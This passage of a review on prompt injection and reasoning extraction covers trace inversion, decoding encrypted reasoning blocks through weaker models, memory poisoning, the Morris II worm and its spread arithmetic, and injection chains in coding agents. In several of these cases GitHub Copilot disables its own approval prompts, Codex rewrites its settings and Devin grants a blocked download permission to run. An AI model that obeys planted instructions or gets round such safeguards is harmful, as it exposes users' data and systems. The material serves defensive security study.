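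An attacker who wants training data may not care about the difference. Lu and colleagues collected traces for 10,000 questions and used them to train a smaller student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows the student's percentage scores on four maths tests and one coding test, with Qwen3-14B as the teacher. The last column is the simple average of the other five.

| Training material | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | JEE maths (strict marking) | LiveCodeBench | Average |
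|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 8.9 | 2.2 | 32.2 | 15.8 | 26.0 |
| Answers only | 25.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 17.6 | 15.2 |
| Summaries of traces | 69.3 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 25.7 | 18.3 | 26.0 |
| Visible traces with correct answers | 75.8 | 14.4 | 13.3 | 35.2 | 19.0 | 31.5 |
| True hidden traces | 70.3 | 14.4 | 13.3 | 48.5 | 14.7 | 32.2 |

Across both victim models, Lu and colleagues report that students trained on visible traces scored 2.09 times as high as those trained on answers alone, and 96.7% as high as those trained on the true hidden traces. The first figure exaggerates the benefit, because training on answers alone made the student much worse. Its MATH500 score fell from 71.0% to 25.5%, probably because it learned to answer without writing out its working. Training on visible traces raised the average score by 5.5 points, or about a fifth, over the untrained student's.

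Results also varied widely between the tests behind the 96.7% figure. Visible traces did better than the true ones on MATH500 but much worse on the JEE questions, which come from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The researchers also chose each student's best version by its scores on these same tests, which probably makes the trained students look somewhat better than they are.

Training the victim model to resist the attack reduced the overlap between Qwen3-14B's visible and hidden traces from 0.482 to 0.154, but the answer match rate also fell from 33.8% to 13.3%. A provider would be unlikely to accept that loss.

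The paper's main text says that the researchers did not extract hidden reasoning from closed commercial models, but an appendix in a later version describes using the method on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and training a larger student model on the results. The student's score rose from 77.9% to 81.9% on MATH500 and from 11.1% to 22.2% on AIME 2025. These gains show that Gemini's visible reasoning was useful for training, but not that it matched the hidden reasoning, which outsiders cannot see.

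### Reconstructing reasoning from answers and summaries

Zhang and colleagues did not try to make the victim disclose anything. They call their method trace inversion, and it works as follows:

1. The attacker sends public questions to a surrogate, a model that shows its full reasoning. Another model shortens each trace into a summary written in the victim's style.
2. The attacker trains an inversion model to recreate the surrogate's full trace from the question, the summary and the answer.
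3. The attacker sends other questions to the victim and saves its answers and summaries. The inversion model then writes a plausible trace for each one.
4. The student trains on the invented traces together with the victim's real answers.

If b′ is the summary and primes mark data from the surrogate, the inversion model minimises the average of

−log P(t′ | x′, b′, y′).

A separate version leaves out b′, for victims that give no summary.

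The researchers compared the invented traces with real ones from DeepSeek-R1, which they chose as the victim because it shows its reasoning. The real traces averaged 6,131 tokens. Traces from an inversion model trained on a much weaker surrogate averaged 4,972 tokens and had a word-overlap score of 53 out of 100. The score was still 49 without summaries. An untrained model asked to fill in the reasoning produced only about 1,000 tokens and scored 35 to 38.

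Panfilov and colleagues then targeted GPT-5.4 mini, which hides its reasoning. A Qwen student trained on reconstructed traces for 10,000 questions scored 76.0% on MATH500, compared with 68.4% when trained on answers alone. Before training, the student scored 71.2%, so the traces raised its score by 4.8 points. The gap between training on traces and training on answers was much smaller than in the tests by Lu and colleagues, perhaps because GPT-5.4 mini's answers already include a short derivation.

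Some of the benefit could have come from the surrogate's reasoning rather than the victim's. Zhang and colleagues checked this with a surrogate of only 1.5 billion parameters. On JEEBench, a set of science and maths questions, the student scored 31.6% after training on traces reconstructed from GPT-5.4 mini's output, but 19.7% after training on the surrogate's own traces. The victim's answers and summaries therefore contributed a lot. A Llama student gained more, scoring 16.4% after training on summaries and answers and 52.4% after training on reconstructed traces. That gain is harder to interpret because the inversion model in that test had learned from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1.

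When Lu and colleagues tried trace inversion with Qwen3-14B as the victim, their student scored 20.0% on AIME 2025, higher than with their own method. But its coding score fell from 15.8% to 2.6%, and its average across the five tests was no better than the untrained student's. Because trace inversion was a rival to their own method, they may not have got the best possible results from it. Even so, the result suggests that reconstruction works less reliably outside maths.

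In both studies, the student model sometimes learned better from the invented traces than from the true ones. Zhang and colleagues point out that real reasoning contains dead ends and changes of direction, while an invented trace usually goes straight to the answer. An attacker can therefore benefit from a trace even if it doesn't match the real reasoning.

### Reading encrypted reasoning with a weaker model

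In a long conversation, a model may need the reasoning behind its earlier answers. A provider that doesn't want to store this reasoning can send it to the customer's software as an encrypted block, which the software returns with the next request. In the blog post *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (May 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green reports that he could not read or alter these blocks, but that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted old blocks in new conversations, even from a different account. Each company was probably using one key for all its customers.

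In one of Green's tests, a model reasoned about a social security number. When he replayed the block in a different account, the same number appeared there. He could not reliably get models to reveal secrets he had told them to keep. When he reported his findings, OpenAI said it could not reproduce them, and Anthropic said it saw no security implications.

Panfilov and colleagues found a more reliable method. They attached an encrypted block of reasoning from a strong model to a request to a weaker model from the same company, and got the weaker model to write out the contents. The provider's server decrypted the block, so the researchers never needed the key. Strong models are trained extensively not to disclose their reasoning, but weaker ones often have less of this training. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 could write out traces from several stronger Claude models with a single fixed prompt, while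 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna needed different prompts and repeated attempts. Claude Fable 5 was already protected because no other Claude model could read its blocks.

Panfilov and colleagues had no original traces for comparison, so they checked the length. Providers charge for reasoning by the token and report how many tokens the model used. For each model, the researchers decoded its reasoning on 120 programming problems, fed the text back to the same model as ordinary input and compared its token count with the reported one. The median ratio was 1.00 for all three providers, and 82 to 89% of traces were within 5% of the original length.

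A matching length does not prove that the words match, since a paraphrase could be equally long. But a weaker model inventing the reasoning would be unlikely to get the length right so consistently. The decoded traces also contained passwords and other details that did not appear in the visible conversation and that the weaker model could hardly have guessed.

Panfilov and colleagues estimated that decoding 10,000 traces with Haiku 4.5 would cost about $720. They allowed 12,000 tokens of input and 12,000 of output for each trace:

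10,000 × 12,000 = 120 million tokens in each direction.

The $720 estimate assumes that a million input tokens and a million output tokens together cost $6. It leaves out the cost of generating the traces with the stronger model and of any failed attempts. An attacker who found reasoning blocks in other people's published logs would not have to pay to generate them.

Raymond (2026) points out in *AIの“秘密の思考”が抜き取られるおそれ 過去にログを公開した開発者は要注意* that the study did not show that anyone could use stolen traces to build a model as good as the leading ones. Panfilov and colleagues looked for signs that existing models had learned from such traces. They started the reasoning of Moonshot's Kimi K3 with the first 1% of an Opus 4.8 trace and let it continue. On 29 of 30 questions, Kimi K3's visible answer then shared more phrases with Opus's answer than it did without the Opus opening. Thinking Machines' Inkling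 showed no comparable change. The researchers say the result cannot establish that Moonshot copied Claude, and Moonshot has denied using distillation to make Kimi K3.

### Secrets in published sessions

Developers often publish records of their coding agents' sessions, including the encrypted blocks. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 of these sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face and decoded 315,320 blocks. A language model flagged 1,028 of the blocks (0.3%), from 328 sessions (4.9%), as containing private information. Some sessions were benchmark runs, where much of the personal data belonged to invented people, but the researchers also found 62 API keys and 33 passwords in real users' sessions.

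Most of this information was also in the visible text. Of the 704 private items decoded from genuine sessions, only 64 (9%) appeared nowhere else in the conversation. A developer who checked only the readable text before publishing a session would have missed those items.

Asking an agent to clean up a session before publication could make the problem worse. The agent reread the conversation and listed the sensitive details in its hidden reasoning to decide what to remove. This cleaned the visible text but left a list of the secrets in the encrypted reasoning block. Panfilov and colleagues advise developers to delete reasoning blocks before sharing sessions that contained private information. Anyone who has already published such blocks should also replace the passwords and keys the agent saw.

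### Which of these attacks are prompt injection?

Trace inversion is not prompt injection, because the victim model only answers ordinary questions. Exposure prompting is closer to prompt injection. In the Qwen tests, it fit the definition of direct injection because the user's prompt overrode a developer's instruction to keep the reasoning in its block. Against a commercial model with no system prompt, it would be a jailbreak, because it would overcome only the provider's training.

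Getting a weaker model to disclose a trace is a jailbreak, much like Alibaba's requests for Claude's reasoning, although Panfilov and colleagues write of "injecting" the trace into that model. The attack worked because of a failure of access control: the server accepted a block without checking which user or conversation it came from. The same failure allowed the theft of secrets from published sessions, whose owners might not have been using the model at the time.

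The researchers did find one genuine form of indirect injection. An attacker can plant an instruction in an encrypted block and publish a session containing it. A victim who resumes that session sends the block back to the provider, and the model treats the instruction as its own earlier reasoning. In a small demonstration, the researchers planted an instruction to upload presentation files to an outside server. They then asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a script to add a slide to a presentation, and the script it wrote added the slide but also uploaded the file.

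In a longer test, Opus 4.7 continued a poisoned research session and uploaded its notes to the researchers' server after every change. Neither a victim reading the session nor a filter checking its visible text could have found the instruction. However, the attack requires the victim to continue a stranger's session, and these demonstrations did not measure how often it works.

### Repairing the encrypted blocks

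Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers could keep the reasoning on their own servers and send the customer's software only a random identifier, which would be useless to anyone trying to decode the reasoning. This would remove the block altogether, but it would add storage costs and complicate the service. It would also be difficult to offer to customers who pay for a service that retains none of their data.

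If providers continue to send blocks to customers, they can bind each one to the account that produced it. The server adds the user's identity to the data that the encryption protects against tampering, and rejects the block if another account sends it. This needs no extra storage. It prevents strangers from decoding published sessions and stops a poisoned block from working in another user's account. But it does not stop distillers, who can decode blocks from their own accounts.

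Binding a block to its conversation makes distillation harder as well. In the proposed scheme, each block carries a fingerprint that depends on the block before it:

fₙ₊₁ = H(user ‖ session ‖ H(τₙ ‖ salt₂) ‖ salt₁).

Here τₙ is the reasoning in block n, fₙ₊₁ is the fingerprint attached to the next block, ‖ joins pieces of data, and the salts are extra values mixed in. H is a hash function, which turns data into a short code that changes completely if the data changes. If an attacker moves a block to a new conversation, the session and the preceding block differ, so the fingerprint no longer matches and the server rejects the request.

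The attacker could still replay an entire conversation in order and ask a weaker model to continue it. Providers cannot simply ban this, because customers legitimately switch to a cheaper model partway through a task. Customers also branch conversations and shorten old ones to save space, so the scheme has to allow for missing blocks. None of this protects sessions that people have already published. To protect those, the provider has to retire the old keys, which also prevents customers from resuming their own saved sessions unless the provider reissues the blocks.

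After Panfilov and colleagues reported the flaw, their attacks stopped working. The researchers say providers now tie blocks to the conversation and the model that produced them. Assodigitale's *Ricercatori estraggono il ragionamento nascosto dei modelli IA* quotes an Anthropic spokesman as saying the company was developing short-term measures, and that the researchers had not obtained its encryption keys or taken personal data from its systems. Google and OpenAI did not comment at the time. Panfilov said some traces could still be extracted and a complete solution would require changing the basic design of the interfaces.

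OpenAI gave its own account on 30 September, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. From 1 July, the company had detected attempts to extract hidden reasoning, including 16,000 requests in a late-July surge, but it did not say how many succeeded. One method involved replaying encrypted blocks in other conversations. OpenAI said it had stopped people from decoding other users' blocks, strengthened the separation between users and model families, and added checks for reasoning in streamed answers. It was still working to extend these protections to models hosted by partners.

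The August repairs left another way to expose hidden reasoning. OpenAI also encrypts the summary it makes when it compresses a long conversation. The security company Xint hid a model's reasoning in one of these summaries and got older models to repeat it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. OpenAI fixed this on 23 October 2026. A provider therefore has to secure every encrypted item that might contain hidden reasoning, not only the blocks labelled as reasoning.

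Even if every block is secured, the model has to read its earlier reasoning to continue a conversation, so someone may still persuade it to reveal that reasoning. The length of the reasoning can also leak information. Green put a secret in an application's instructions and told the model not to reveal it. He then asked for a calculation that would be short or long depending on one bit of the secret, with the same visible answer either way. He could tell which calculation the model had done from either the size of the encrypted block or the response time. Better encryption would not prevent this, because a user can measure the response time without access to the block.

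## How can an injection last, spread and take new orders?

An instruction hidden in an encrypted reasoning block takes effect only if the victim resumes a stranger's session. The attacker can avoid this limit by putting the instruction somewhere the application reads automatically, such as a mailbox or the assistant's long-term memory. The storage location determines how often the application rereads the instruction.

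### Stored documents and long-term memory

ChatGPT adds all its saved memories to each new conversation, so an injected instruction stored there returns no matter what the user asks, whereas one in an email returns only when a search retrieves that email. Other products search their saved notes and load only those that seem relevant, so Brodt and colleagues' claim that long-term memory guarantees reactivation holds for ChatGPT's design but not for theirs.

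Johann Rehberger demonstrated the danger in September 2024 in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. The attack on ChatGPT's macOS app worked as follows:

1. The user asked ChatGPT to read a web page or document that contained the attacker's instructions.
2. The instructions made ChatGPT save a note in its memory.
3. In every later chat, the note made ChatGPT leak the user's messages and its own replies through the address of an invisible image.

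Rehberger warned OpenAI in May that a web page could plant false memories, but the company closed his report as a model safety issue rather than a security concern. In June he sent a demonstration that also stole data, and OpenAI fixed the app in September. The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024) reports that OpenAI had extended the memory feature to Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise users at the start of that month.

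The fix blocked the image but did not stop web pages from writing to memory. A year later, ZombieAgent could still plant instructions there, The Hacker News reported. Microsoft's Copilot Personal had the same problem. *CoSnitch* (2026), a report from the security company Varonis, describes a user asking Copilot to summarise a web page, where hidden text made it save the attacker's instructions. In one example, the planted memory made Copilot describe a known software flaw as harmless, so the attack could do damage without sending any data out. Changing the password did not remove the memory. Varonis says it lasts "forever", but the user can delete it in the settings. Microsoft fixed the flaw on 18 August 2026, eight months after Varonis reported it, and Varonis saw no sign that criminals had used it. Rehberger also combined memory poisoning with data theft in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version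 for companies. Microsoft has fixed those flaws too, according to Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*.

### How often planted memories take effect

A planted memory works only if the application saves it and retrieves it in a later session, and the model then acts on it. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured each step on six models. They added instructions to ordinary documents to make the assistant save something false about the user, such as a preference for a brand or a habit of uploading files to a certain site.

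When the models managed their own memory, they saved between 64% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 99.8% (GPT-5.5) of the false memories meant to influence conversations. Sonnet saved only 6.5% of those meant to change an agent's actions, while the other models saved at least 67%. The results depended heavily on how the instruction was worded. For example, GPT-5.5 saved only 4.2% of the false memories meant to influence conversations when the researchers disguised the instruction as a user review.

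In the later sessions, a separate language model chose which memories to load. It loaded the false memory for 90 to 98% of requests on a related subject and 3 to 18% of unrelated requests. Once the memory was loaded, models acted on it in 42 to 89% of related sessions and at most 17% of unrelated ones. Counting all three steps, the attack succeeded in 41 to 74% of related conversations, 3 to 66% of related agent tasks, and at most 5% of unrelated sessions of either kind.

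Most planted memories would therefore usually stay inactive in such a system. Rehberger's attack avoided this problem because his note applied to every conversation, whatever the subject.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their successful attacks by hand on live products. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts. The attack therefore works outside the laboratory, but 24 of 25 is not a fair estimate of its success rate, because the researchers chose examples that had already worked.

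*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five open-source memory systems. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked through 93 series of tasks, starting each task with a fresh context window and whatever the memory system retrieved. The attacker's text appeared once, in a tool result during the first task. The researchers repeated the test after another model had improved the attacker's wording through trial and error.

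| Memory system | Saved after the first task | Retrieved in later tasks | Obeyed in later tasks | Obeyed in later tasks, improved wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |

Graphiti nearly always saved the attacker's text, but its search returns short facts about how things are related, and these often left out the instruction. Finding an instruction in memory therefore doesn't prove that the agent will retrieve it.

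With the improved wording, the agent on all five systems obeyed more often in later tasks than when it first read the text. On A-MEM, it obeyed in 19% of first tasks and 44% of later ones. A test of only the agent's immediate response would have badly underestimated the risk.

The instruction could also multiply within a single memory. When the agent acted on the instruction, the memory system recorded what had happened, and that record could contain another copy. With the improved wording, new copies appeared in 54% of the later tasks in which Letta retrieved the instruction, up from 23% with the original wording. A user who deletes only the original note may leave copies behind.

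These agents started with empty memories, which helped the attacker. In another test, on a mixture of task types, the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations. The agent then followed the injected instructions in at most about 5% of later tasks on any system. On Letta the rate fell to zero, from about 15% without the earlier conversations. But a low rate per task can still add up over a run, and on Memora the agent followed the instructions in at least one later task in 45% of runs.

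*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving more information helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities to poison the memory. Limiting memory to reduce this risk can therefore make agents worse at long tasks.

### Sending new orders

Only two of the cases that Brodt and colleagues collected used prompts alone for command and control, which lets the attacker change the orders later.

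Rehberger produced the first, against ChatGPT, in October 2024. Embrace The Red's *AI Domination* describes how he used a page on GitHub to plant a note in ChatGPT's memory. The note made ChatGPT open another GitHub page at the start of each new chat and follow the instructions there. ChatGPT saved copies of pages it had opened, so a single page would have kept supplying the same orders. Rehberger therefore had ChatGPT store a count in its memory and open the next page in a numbered series each time. His orders changed the user's name in ChatGPT's memory and made ChatGPT generate an image.

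The attack needed a memory that untrusted pages could write to, a browsing tool, and a site that ChatGPT would open and the attacker could post on. To steal data as well, Rehberger needed a permitted site whose visitor log he could read. He could not see GitHub's log, so he used an account on Microsoft's cloud storage service.

Anyone who used ChatGPT with memory and browsing could have been exposed, though this was a demonstration and not a criminal campaign. Rehberger reported the problem to OpenAI in early October 2024 and recommended that ChatGPT ask users before saving memories. His post doesn't mention a fix. OpenAI later limited the addresses ChatGPT can open automatically to those its crawler has already seen, which might block newly created pages. But this rule checks only the address, not the current text, so an attacker could still try editing a page the crawler had already visited.

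In the second case, from Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026), the victim clicked a link to Microsoft's real Copilot site, and the link supplied a prompt that ran automatically, without needing a saved note. Copilot treated the attacker's words as the user's own. The prompt sent Copilot to the attacker's server, which replied with requests for one piece of information after another, including the user's location and a summary of their last conversation. Copilot removed sensitive data from the first web request but not from repeat requests, so the researchers had it do everything twice.

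The exchange could continue after the victim closed the Copilot tab. Varonis says an attacker could take any amount or type of data, but the server could get only what that user's Copilot could reach. Someone reading the original prompt could not have known what the server would request next.

Reprompt affected Copilot Personal, not Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Windows Central (2026), Varonis reported the flaw in August 2025 and Microsoft had fixed it by 13 January 2026. The Next Web reports that Varonis later used another one-click attack, SearchLeak, against Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version, and that Microsoft rated that flaw critical.

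The two attacks require different clean-up. Rehberger's attack would keep fetching orders until someone deleted the note or blocked the pages the orders came from. Reprompt left no note to delete, but the attacker's control depended on keeping one exchange going.

### The Morris II email worm

An attacker can reach more victims if each compromised assistant passes the instructions on. In March 2024, researchers demonstrated this with Morris II, a worm that targeted email assistants. These assistants stored incoming mail and retrieved relevant messages when they drafted replies. Brodt and colleagues describe a cycle that works roughly like this:

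1. The attacker sends an email containing instructions, and the assistant's mail store keeps it.
2. The assistant retrieves the email while drafting a message.
3. The instructions use role-play to jailbreak the model. They make it leak data or write spam, and copy the instructions into the outgoing message.
4. The recipient's assistant stores that message, and the cycle starts again.

The demonstration shows that the steps can connect. How far such a worm would get in a real company depends on R, the average number of other assistants that each compromised assistant goes on to compromise. For an email worm,

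R = m × a × s × c.

Here m is the number of messages a compromised assistant sends before someone stops it, and a is the share that go to people with a vulnerable assistant. The term s is the chance that the recipient's assistant later retrieves the message, and c is the chance that it then obeys and copies the instructions.

Suppose that m = 30, a = 0.2, s = 0.5 and c = 0.4. These numbers are invented for illustration. Then

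R = 30 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2.

When R is 1.2, each compromised assistant compromises an average of 1.2 others. One compromised assistant then leads to an average of 1.2 more in the first round, 1.44 in the second and about six in the tenth, for a total of about 32 after ten rounds, including the first assistant. If employees check every outgoing draft and catch half of the infected ones, R falls to 0.6, and the worm dies out after compromising an average of 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 assistants, including the first.

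The worm grows only if R is above 1, so even a weak defence can matter. In this example, a filter that catches one infected message in five would lower R to 0.96, though the attacker could improve the wording to raise c again. R is an average, so one assistant that writes to a company-wide mailing list could infect many others even if most assistants infect none. R also falls as the worm spreads, because more recipients already have it.

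Several things lower R in practice:

- Requiring a person to approve each message reduces m, provided that people actually read the drafts.
- If colleagues use different assistants, the same text may not work on all of them, which reduces a.
- A large mailbox may reduce s, because more messages compete for retrieval. MemoryDojo found this effect in agents' memories, not in email.
- A provider can reduce c for all its customers at once by updating the model or the application.
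- Software can compare outgoing messages with incoming ones and block suspicious copies. Brodt and colleagues point out that this works only after the first infection and needs updating as attackers change their methods.

The worms in the 36 collected cases were all research demonstrations, not real outbreaks. They were Morris II, Prompt Infection and AgentHopper, which spreads through code repositories. The collection ends in January 2026, so it would not include a later outbreak. Attackers outside research do seem interested in memory poisoning that doesn't spread. MemoryDojo cites a February 2026 report in which Microsoft warned of a rise in "AI Recommendation Poisoning", the manipulation of AI memory for profit.

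### Agents that enlist other agents

Agents that work together often exchange requests directly, so an injection can spread between them without email. In Prompt Infection, an October 2024 demonstration, instructions from a web page, PDF or email passed from one agent to the next.

An injection can also make one agent use others without infecting them. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* describes a test on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to handle support tickets. In late 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni wrote a ticket that told any AI agent reading it to email him sensitive data from someone else's ticket. The agent that read it had a simple job, such as sorting tickets, but it called on other agents that could look up customer records and send email, which carried out the request.

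A review of each agent on its own could miss this danger, because the agent that reads tickets may be unable to send data out, and the one that sends email may never read anything from a stranger. Together, they complete the lethal trifecta. The agents also ran with the permissions of whoever had triggered them, often an administrator.

ServiceNow told Costello the system was working "as designed". It updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but left communication between agents on by default. Costello thinks companies should have to turn it on themselves. He also says the only real fix is to have a person approve the agents' actions, which would defeat much of the purpose of automating them. That probably overstates the difficulty, because a company could let agents that read outsiders' tickets call only agents that cannot send data out, or run every agent involved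 with the permissions of the person who filed the ticket. Some automated tasks would stop working, but Costello could not have used his ticket to have another customer's data emailed to him with an administrator's access.

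## How does an injection lead to code execution, theft of money or physical effects?

The agents in the ServiceNow test could look up records and send email. A coding agent can also run commands, because it has to install software and test what it writes. Brodt and colleagues note that an injection leads to code execution only in applications that have a tool for running commands.

Coding agents also read a lot of text written by strangers, including bug reports, web pages and the notes that come with packages (ready-made code from public libraries). Many of these agents run on a computer that holds the developer's passwords and the keys for publishing software. A developer who asks for help with a bug may therefore give the agent all three parts of the lethal trifecta, along with the ability to run programs.

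AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a demonstration in which the user only had to ask Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex to check the security of a third-party library, and an injection then led to unauthorised code execution. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

### How GitHub Copilot turned off its own approvals

Rehberger found in 2025 that an injection could make GitHub Copilot stop asking the developer for permission. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* sets out the attack, which the public catalogue of software flaws lists as CVE-2025-53773. It worked in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, and each step relied on a different design decision:

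| What happened | Design decision that allowed it |
|---|---|
| Copilot read a source file containing Rehberger's instructions | Outside text entered the same context window as the developer's request |
| Copilot edited the project's settings file | It could write to the project folder without approval, and the editor saved each change at once instead of showing it for review |
| Copilot stopped asking for approval | The setting that turned off confirmations was in that folder, worked by default although it was experimental, and took effect immediately |
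| Copilot ran Rehberger's command | It had a tool for running commands, and nobody now had to approve its use |

Copilot asked for approval before running dangerous commands, but the agent could edit the file that controlled this safeguard. The approvals were still useful because the model itself could be tricked. The Stack reports that GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin could reliably trick even Claude Sonnet 4, the most resistant model he tested, and concluded that people still had to watch what the model did.

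Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft was already tracking it and fixed it in its August updates. GCVE, a vulnerability database, lists Visual Studio 2022 versions from 17.14.0 to just before 17.14.12 as affected. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation as of 13 August in MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773*, the official record, but that was too early to cover attacks on people who were slow to update.

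Rehberger doesn't explain in his post how the patch works, so it's unclear whether it covers the other files he found in the project folder that could also lead to code execution. Some of these files defined automated tasks, and others listed the tools an agent could use. Developers often run several agents on one project, so one agent could loosen the settings of another. He recommended that a person approve every file change before the editor saves it.

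The same access could let an attack spread. Malware on the developer's computer could add the instructions to other projects there and upload the changes. Colleagues who downloaded those projects would then expose their own agents to the instructions. Rehberger's post describes this without demonstrating it, but the research worm AgentHopper did spread this way. He also tried writing instructions in invisible characters, which worked several times, but he found them unreliable, and models often refused to follow them.

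### How a public comment can reach a build system

Many projects run agents in their build systems, which test and publish software automatically. On GitHub, a workflow (an automated job) that runs an agent can start whenever someone opens an issue, so an attacker doesn't have to wait for a developer to prompt it.

In February 2026, someone published an altered version of the command-line program for Cline, an open-source coding agent. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account. In December 2025, Cline had added a workflow in which Claude read each new GitHub issue and could run commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the workflow inserted its title directly into Claude's prompt.

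The workflow could read Cline's code but not change it, and it had no access to the publishing keys. An attacker could get around these limits as follows:

1. Instructions in an issue title make Claude run the attacker's code.
2. The code replaces files in a cache, a store of reusable files that saves time during builds. All of the project's workflows share it.
3. The workflow that publishes a test release each night loads the altered files and runs them.
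4. The attacker's code copies the publishing keys from the nightly workflow. Those keys also work for the releases that ordinary users install.

The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and explained the chain in a blog post, *Clinejection*. He tested the injection on his own copy of the project, where Claude Opus 4.5 ran his code in every attempt. He reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January, got no useful reply, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys, but it deleted the wrong key for npm, the public registry that distributes the command-line program.

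On 17 February, someone used the key that Cline had missed to publish version 2.3.0. The program itself was unchanged, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate agent that users had not asked for. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and says nobody took user data. The security company StepSecurity estimated that the altered package was downloaded about 4,000 times (The Hacker News, 2026).

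The compromise was real, but the evidence that it began with a prompt injection is circumstantial. Khan saw failures in the nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February that suggested someone had tampered with the cache. He calls the issue-reading agent "the most obvious path" but says it is unclear how the intruder got in. Rizwan explains what an attacker could have done with an issue title but doesn't identify an issue that was used this way. Nobody has publicly established who the intruder was.

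Cline has since removed its issue-reading agents and stopped using cached files in workflows that handle publishing keys. It also replaced its permanent npm key with a system that ties each release to a particular workflow run. Rizwan concludes that giving a model command access while it reads public issues amounts to giving every GitHub user that access.

Google made a different mistake in the repository for its Agent Development Kit, a set of tools for building agents. One agent analysed new issues and posted comments from a bot account. Another agent, which could change code, started when a trusted collaborator posted a particular command as a comment, and GitHub counted the bot as a collaborator. Pillar Security showed that an issue containing an injection could make the first agent post the command, according to The Hacker News' *Google Deletes 3 ADK AI Workflows After Malicious GitHub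 Issue* (2026). The workflow checked who had posted the comment but not who had caused it, so an attacker could misuse the bot's authority, a standard example of the confused deputy problem.

The agent that changed code could run only two approved programs, but it could also write files, and one of the programs, Git, can be made to run other files. Pillar's researchers used this to run their own code and copy the bot's access token, a key to its account. Google deleted the workflows in a change dated 9 June 2026. Pillar's attack was a demonstration, and no real attack is known. The public evidence doesn't show whether the token could have been used to alter the kit that developers download.

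An attacker can also collect stolen keys on GitHub itself. In a demonstration called "Comment and Control", Aonan Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University made Anthropic's and Google's GitHub agents post their own keys in public comments. GitHub gave its Copilot agent more protection by keeping keys away from the agent's commands, scanning its output for secrets and restricting its network access with a firewall. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that the keys were still available elsewhere on the machine, that encoding them defeated the scanner, and that an ordinary code upload carried them past the firewall. GitHub first called this a known limitation of the design, then paid a $500 reward and announced plans for more narrowly scoped keys and tighter network controls.

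Novee Security demonstrated similar attacks on workflows that used Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. The vendors issued fixes, but each project still decides what its agent may read and which keys are available where it runs. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee found comparable set-ups in more than 100 public repositories.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

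In October 2026, Forever Security said its software had blocked an attempted attack on a customer's computer. The attacker used an AGENTS.md file, a plain text file in which developers leave instructions for coding agents. The file was in the Downloads folder. Nobody knows how it got there, but a website can save a file to that folder without the user's permission. The file was disguised as routine engineering guidelines and contained instructions for Codex to install a malicious npm package, which npm has since removed.

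Forever then ran the file itself, mostly with a harmless program in place of the malware. Codex followed the file's instructions in more than 90% of attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). Codex follows such files only in trusted folders, but Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. The agent first changed its own settings, as in the Copilot attack. The change applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session ran the attacker's command, in any project.

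Forever also tested a file written for Claude Code, which it found much harder to fool. The file asked the agent to send its traffic through another server, presented as the company's own, and Claude agreed about half the time. The traffic contained the user's login token, which let the researchers take over the account without running any code. The success rates for Codex and Claude Code are for different attacks, so they don't measure how much safer Claude Code is.

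Nakibly (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, looked for real injection attempts by searching GitHub's issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI. He found 2,281 examples, most of them harmless. According to HeadTopics' *GitHubに「人には見えない隠し文字」 小型AIの操作狙うものも……1億4500万件を調査*, 67% were hidden notes that projects used to coordinate their own agents. Only 43 examples were attacks on other people's agents, and 44% of those attacks tried to steal credentials.

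When the study replayed the 43 attacks on five models, four of the models never complied. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast model of the kind projects choose for sorting large numbers of issues, complied with eight of the attacks. An attempt on GitHub therefore does not prove a compromise. The study also searched only for hidden text, so it would miss visible instructions, such as the issue title Khan tested against Cline's agent.

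### When the attacker no longer needs the model

An attacker who relies on prompts alone has to get the model to follow the attacker's instructions at every step. Once the agent has started the attacker's program, the computer runs that program's commands without the model judging whether they are suspicious. The attacker can then use standard hacking tools and reach anything the program's user account can reach, including files for which the agent has no tool. Closing the chat or improving the model's training does not remove the program.

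Rehberger demonstrated how an injection can lead to code execution in a test of Devin, a coding agent from Cognition. Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* recounts that he asked Devin to investigate a GitHub issue that mentioned a support tool on a website he controlled. Devin visited the site, followed a link and downloaded a program. The operating system refused to run the file because it lacked permission, so Devin granted it and tried again.

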